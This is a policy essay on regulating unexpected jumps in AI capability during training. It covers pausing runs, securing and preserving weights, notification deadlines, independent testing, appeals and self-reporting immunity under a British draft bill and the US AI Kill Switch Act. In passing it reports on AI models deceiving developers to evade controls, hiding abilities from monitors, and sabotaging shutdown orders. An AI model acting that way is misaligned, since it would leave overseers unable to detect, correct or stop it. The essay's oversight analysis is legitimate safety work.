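A developer that sees an unexpected jump in a model's ability has to act before it knows whether the jump is real. A sensible response would follow this order:

1. Stop further training.
2. Secure the weights and preserve the records.
3. Notify the authority.
4. Have independent testers check the result.
5. Classify the model.
6. Release, restrict, modify or destroy it.

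Quick, reversible steps come first, such as pausing a run, because a company can't recover a model once it has deleted every copy.

No law in force requires the whole sequence, but three bills contain parts of it. The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the government opposes, has the most detailed powers (section numbers here are from ControlAI's draft). The Sanders-Casar bill is still in committee. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the third, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down dangerous AI systems. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress begins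 in January.

### Stopping the run

The developer should stop the run without waiting for an authority, which would usually be too slow. Suppose a model in training unexpectedly scores 76 on the AI research test from the earlier example, where the legal limit is 80. If it is gaining two points a day, it will reach the limit in two days, before an authority that needs five days to decide can act. A pause is also fairly cheap. If the run uses 1,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, every day of delay costs $72,000.

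A law could require a developer to stop whenever its model scores well above the forecast the developer filed before the run. Companies might then file inflated forecasts, so the law should also require them to stop at a fixed distance below the line, such as ten points.

Stopping the training run may not be enough, because engineers could still turn the model into a superintelligence by using it to write better scaffolds or design training methods. The company should use the new version only for testing. Restricting use is much harder when customers already rely on the model, since a sudden shutdown could disable a hospital's software. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider moving such customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

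If the developer doesn't stop, the British draft offers two ways to force it to. One is a suspension notice, which the home secretary can issue under section 26 to someone who has probably broken the law or is likely to, if continuing the activity creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. This power might not cover a company that took every required precaution and was surprised by the result.

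Section 29 covers the surprised company better. The home secretary can issue an emergency direction when a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if nobody has broken a rule. The direction can stop an activity, restrict the use of chips or require other proportionate steps. This power is the closest thing to a rule for near misses in any of the three bills. But the four listed skills don't include AI research, which the draft treats separately as an accelerant. A model that suddenly became much better at designing AI would not trigger section 29 unless it also improved at something on the list, such as hacking. Ministers could fix this by adding AI research to the list.

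### Preserving the evidence or destroying the model

Destroying the weights immediately would prevent theft and conversion. It would also make it much harder to find out whether the jump was real, because testers could no longer ask the model new questions. If the company destroyed its training records too, nobody could work out what caused the jump or warn other developers about it.

Deleting a model also achieves less than it seems to if the company keeps an earlier checkpoint, the training data and the code. It can probably recreate a model that took ten days to train in another ten days. Section 17 of the British draft therefore requires a court to order the destruction of partly trained models, data, code, hardware and backups as well as the final weights, except for items it needs as evidence. But this applies only after a conviction for developing superintelligence, and a near miss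 may never lead to one.

The danger of keeping a model grows with time. If thieves have a 5 per cent chance of stealing it in any year, they have about a 0.4 per cent chance over 30 days (1 − 0.95^(30/365)) and a 14 per cent chance over three years. Storing a dangerous model for a month of testing is therefore much less risky than storing it indefinitely, so any order to preserve one should have an end date.

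The company can reduce the risk further by encrypting the weights, moving one copy to a computer with no network connection and deleting the others. It should also record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from all the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, so testers can later confirm that they have the original model.

No single organisation should be able to unlock the file. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number *k*, and a computer picks a second number *a* at random. The company receives *k* + *a*, the authority *k* + 2*a* and a court *k* + 3*a*. Any two of them can work out *k*. The company and the authority, for example, can double the company's number and subtract the authority's:

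2(*k* + *a*) − (*k* + 2*a*) = *k*.

Nobody can recover the key from one share. Real systems store each share as the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. A thief would need the file and two of the shares. If the company refused to cooperate, the authority could still open the model with the court's help.

Section 27 of the British draft is weaker than this. A preservation notice can forbid a company from deleting or altering a model, but officials would need an emergency direction to make the company encrypt the model, disconnect it or remove spare copies. The notice also takes effect only on arrival, so a manager could delete the checkpoint before then. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same timing problem, because its duty to preserve weights and usage records begins only after an emergency order. A duty to preserve should begin automatically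 when the unexpected result occurs.

Deleting the model immediately may still be right if the weights aren't safe where they are, for example because an intruder is already in the company's network. The company should then delete every copy it can't isolate. If it can't isolate any, it should save the test results and training records and delete the model.

### Notification deadlines and harmless jumps

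Existing rules mostly require companies to report harm. The table lists the notification requirements in laws already in force, a state law that takes effect in January 2027, and the three bills.

| Law or bill | Status | Deadline | Does it cover a jump that caused no harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice of a large model | In force | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or the developer knows it will | Only if training also crosses 10²⁵ FLOP |
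| EU AI Act, serious incidents | In force | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Generally no |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Generally no |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Generally no |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | 15 days | Not if the jump appears only in a test |
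| British draft | Before Parliament | None | Yes, under section 29, but reporting is voluntary |
| Sanders-Casar bill | In committee | None in the sponsors' summary | Possibly, through federal monitoring |

California's law has one important exception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. This applies when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A summary might mention a jump in capability, but it could arrive long after the company had finished training.

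The AI Kill Switch Act also covers some behaviour that does no damage, such as a model hiding an ability from a monitoring system or sabotaging an order to shut it down. But a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system or provoking it to misbehave to find its weaknesses. Developers usually discover a jump in ability by testing, and sandbagging happens in tests by definition, so the bill would exclude both. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations and involved an unreleased model.

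Another gap is that the bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. At $3 per chip-hour, training the earlier model with 70 billion weights would cost only about $13 million. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill also wouldn't cover models with freely available weights, because a company can't fix copies that other people have downloaded.

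A 15-day deadline suits a report on damage that has already happened, but it is too long for a model that someone could convert in three weeks. If the developer keeps training and reports on day 15, and the authority needs five days to decide and one to act, the authority would not stop the run until day 21, just as it finishes. A better rule would require a short notice within 24 hours, giving the score, the forecast and the location of the weights, and a full report two weeks later.

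Federal law may also change the state deadlines. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers if passed as introduced. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed in November to keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules, but had not yet published revised text.

### Checking the result and choosing a remedy

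Testers should start with the causes of false alarms that are quickest to check. They can set new questions, repeat the test in the previous harness and read the model's work for signs of cheating. If the score holds up, they can train an isolated copy a little further, up to an agreed score, to see how quickly it improves.

The company's own staff should help investigate because they know the model best. They shouldn't decide the findings, though, because they may want to release the model or may have written the forecast that turned out to be wrong. The authority can then choose a remedy that fits the findings.

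| Finding | Suitable decision |
|---|---|
| False alarm | Lift all restrictions and record the cause |
| Below the line and slow to convert | Allow release, but require notice before further training |
| Below the line but convertible | Allow use on monitored servers, and forbid retraining or release of the weights |
| Still uncertain | Keep the model encrypted and set a date for a decision |
| Over the line | Destroy the model once testers have recorded the evidence |

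The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider a similar range of measures for systems already in use, from slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities to shutting it down fully. Slowing a model's answers limits how much work it can do for customers, but doesn't lengthen its conversion time if the owner can still retrain it.

Modifying the model would preserve most of its benefits, but officials would have to confirm that the dangerous ability was gone, and the summary from Sanders and Casar doesn't explain how. Testers could try to teach the model the ability again. Suppose an earlier version needed ten days of training to learn a method of attack. If the modified version relearns it in four hours, the company has hidden the ability rather than removed it. If relearning takes about ten days, the removal has probably worked, though someone might still find a faster way to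 restore the ability.

If a system is actually superintelligent, the summary provides only for its supervised destruction. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, companies that violate the ban could have to surrender their technology to the government to be destroyed. Even then, officials should keep the training records under guard for a limited time so they can recognise the same training method elsewhere.

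### Who decides, and how long an order lasts

Politicians would make the final decisions under all three bills. In the British draft, the home secretary would issue the notices and emergency directions, and could delegate this to a public authority. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would decide after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would have a board of scientific advisers.

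A minister can act quickly and answers to the legislature, but may want to protect a national champion or punish a company that has criticised the government. As a safeguard, a panel of technical experts could publish its finding before the minister chooses a remedy. The minister could disagree with the panel, but would have to explain why in public.

Companies also need a way to challenge a mistake. The British draft has no appeal procedure. A company could probably ask the High Court to review an order, but the judges would mostly examine whether the minister acted lawfully and reasonably, and would be reluctant to decide which test was right. A suspension notice has no maximum length. An emergency direction lasts up to six months, and the home secretary can renew it repeatedly but must review the evidence and give Parliament reasons each time.

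Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary then has five days to reply. If no reply comes, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It must obey the order in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. A company that petitioned at the last moment and disobeyed until the reply was due could owe up to $140 million for those seven days.

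It makes sense to keep an order to stop training in force while the company appeals, since suspending it would give the company time to finish. But an order to destroy a model should wait until the company has had a quick hearing, unless the weights are in immediate danger. If the company wins after the model is gone, the court can only award money.

Emergency orders should also be short at first. At the earlier figure of $72,000 a day for idle chips, a 14-day pause would cost about $1 million and a six-month pause about $13 million. The company would also lose sales while its rivals kept working. The authority could limit these losses by lifting the order as soon as new questions show that the alarm was false, and by compensating companies that reported promptly.

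### Punishment and honest reporting

A company that reports a near miss may be handing prosecutors evidence against itself. Suppose it faces a £100 million fine whether it reports a violation or an inspector discovers it. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, concealment costs £30 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will say nothing. In general, it will report only if

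cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught.

Strict liability makes this worse, because a company that took every precaution and crossed the line by accident faces the same penalty as a careless one.

Aviation has long dealt with this problem. In 1974, a United airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn everyone else. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made much the same mistake and flew into the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

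The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The mistake must have been inadvertent, it can't have involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule.

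In 2001, Denmark introduced a confidential system for reporting aviation incidents that protected people who filed reports from punishment. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the new system's first year. They almost certainly weren't making 60 times as many mistakes, so they must previously have left most of them unreported. The figures show that protection makes people report more, but they don't measure how many accidents this prevented.

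Protections for AI companies that report near misses are harder to design than protections for pilots. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among thousands, but if only five companies train frontier models, removing a company's name from its report won't do much to hide its identity. A company may also lose the use of its model after reporting, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake keeps flying.

Losing the model can matter more to a company than the fine. Suppose the model is worth £500 million and the authority will confiscate it on learning of the jump in capability. Even with full immunity from fines, reporting costs the company £500 million. If there is a 30 per cent chance of discovery, concealment costs more on average only if the fine for it exceeds about £1.2 billion. If protecting employees who report their employer raises that chance to 80 per cent, a fine of just over £125 million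 is enough. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore encourage honest reporting more than very large fines would.

Section 23 of the British draft would require the home secretary to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter people from reporting accidental or unintended results. It would protect people only if they had taken prescribed precautions. The scheme would also reduce the liability of people who help to expose someone else's offence before they come under investigation themselves. Section 24 would protect whistleblowers through secure anonymous channels and criminal penalties for retaliation.

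These are good foundations, but the text has three faults:

- The bill would take effect three months after becoming law, while ministers would have six months to set up the reporting scheme. For up to three months, developers could face life imprisonment with no protected way to report an accident.
- Section 24 grants immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning the part on enforcement. The offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in other parts, so a court might decide that the immunity doesn't cover them.
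- Section 37 allows prosecutors to use information obtained under the enforcement provisions. The new scheme would have to say clearly whether this includes a company's own report.

The AI Kill Switch Act is less generous. Officials would have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but could still impose one.

A better scheme would protect a company from punishment if it had followed the required precautions, stopped training at once, preserved the evidence and reported within 24 hours. The protection wouldn't cover a company that crossed the line deliberately or lied in its report, and it wouldn't allow any company to keep using a dangerous model. Critics can fairly object that any immunity weakens the incentive to be careful, so the precautions have to be demanding and repeated near misses should bring closer supervision. The company can still be strictly liable for compensating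 anyone the model injures.

### Telling other governments

Section 34 of the British draft would require the government to prepare for a dangerous jump. Its plans would cover fast use of the emergency powers, coordination between the armed forces, police and intelligence services, keeping essential services running, and what to tell the public. They would also include sharing information with the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and with other states the home secretary chooses. The plans would cover superintelligence projects abroad as well as in Britain. Officials would have to rehearse the plans every six months.

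It is harder to arrange for the United States and China to tell each other about near misses. In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. It is unclear whether an unexpected test score would count as an incident. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about accidents that risked detonating a nuclear weapon, but neither had to disclose advances in weapon design. A near miss can resemble both an accident and a design advance, because a training run that made an AI more capable than intended may also have revealed a better way to train AI.

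Disclosure could therefore provoke a race. A government told that a foreign laboratory came within two days of superintelligence learns that superintelligence is possible, and may rush to repeat the work. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. A rival who believes that has a strong reason to respond to a warning by speeding up its own work.

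Secrecy can have the same effect. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were building a bomb and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. If a leading AI company suddenly stops a large run and its government says nothing, foreign intelligence services may well assume the worst.

The safest notice would state that a developer had stopped a run and secured the model, without giving the score or the training method. If the authority has lost control of the weights, it should warn other governments immediately and in more detail, because they may have to find and stop copies in their own countries. In other cases it could wait a few days for testers to rule out a false alarm. Such notices would be more believable if foreign inspectors could check them. Representative Ro Khanna called for an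 agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" during Xi's visit, but there is no sign yet that either government would let the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

Allies may worry about these powers too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that abrupt American restrictions on new models had made foreign governments wary of depending on technology that Washington could cut off. In at least one case, the Commerce Department used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A government that uses such powers after a near miss should tell affected allies what access they will lose and for how long.

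### One unexpected checkpoint under two laws

Suppose two countries set the limit at 80 on the AI research test. Country A handles emergencies with the procedures in the AI Kill Switch Act. Country B has the powers in the British draft. It has also added AI research to the listed skills, required companies to stop and report within 24 hours, and given immunity to those that comply. An identical company in each country is ten days into a 21-day run on 1,000 chips. Its model should score 60, but scores 76 and is gaining two points a day.

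| Day | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The result comes from a test, so it isn't a covered incident. Managers suspect leaked questions and continue the run | The company stops the run, encrypts the checkpoint and saves its records |
| 1 | No report is due | The company reports the result. The minister orders it to preserve the model and forbids training for 14 days |
| 2 | The model reaches 80, but nobody tests it that day | Independent testers begin work |
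| 4 | Training continues | New questions give a score of 75, which rules out a false alarm |
| 7 | The weekly test gives 90. The company stops, deletes the new version and keeps the one from day 0 | Testers train an isolated copy for a day. It reaches 77, and they stop as agreed |
| 10 | The government knows nothing | The expert panel classifies the model as below the line but convertible |
| 14 | The government still knows nothing | The minister allows use on monitored servers, forbids retraining and sets a review in 90 days |

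In Country A, the company has built an illegal model by accident and deleted it to avoid prosecution. It still has a checkpoint that two more days of training would make illegal, and it now knows that the training works. The AI Kill Switch Act is designed for systems already in use, so a country that banned superintelligence would need other rules for discoveries made during training.

In Country B, the pause costs the company about $1 million in idle chips. If the new questions had given a score of 60, the minister could have lifted the order on day 4, and the company would have lost about $288,000. The company also loses the stronger model it hoped to sell, which could be worth far more. Its managers might therefore be tempted to hide the result on day 0, and the government would then depend on an engineer who had seen the score and was willing to report it.
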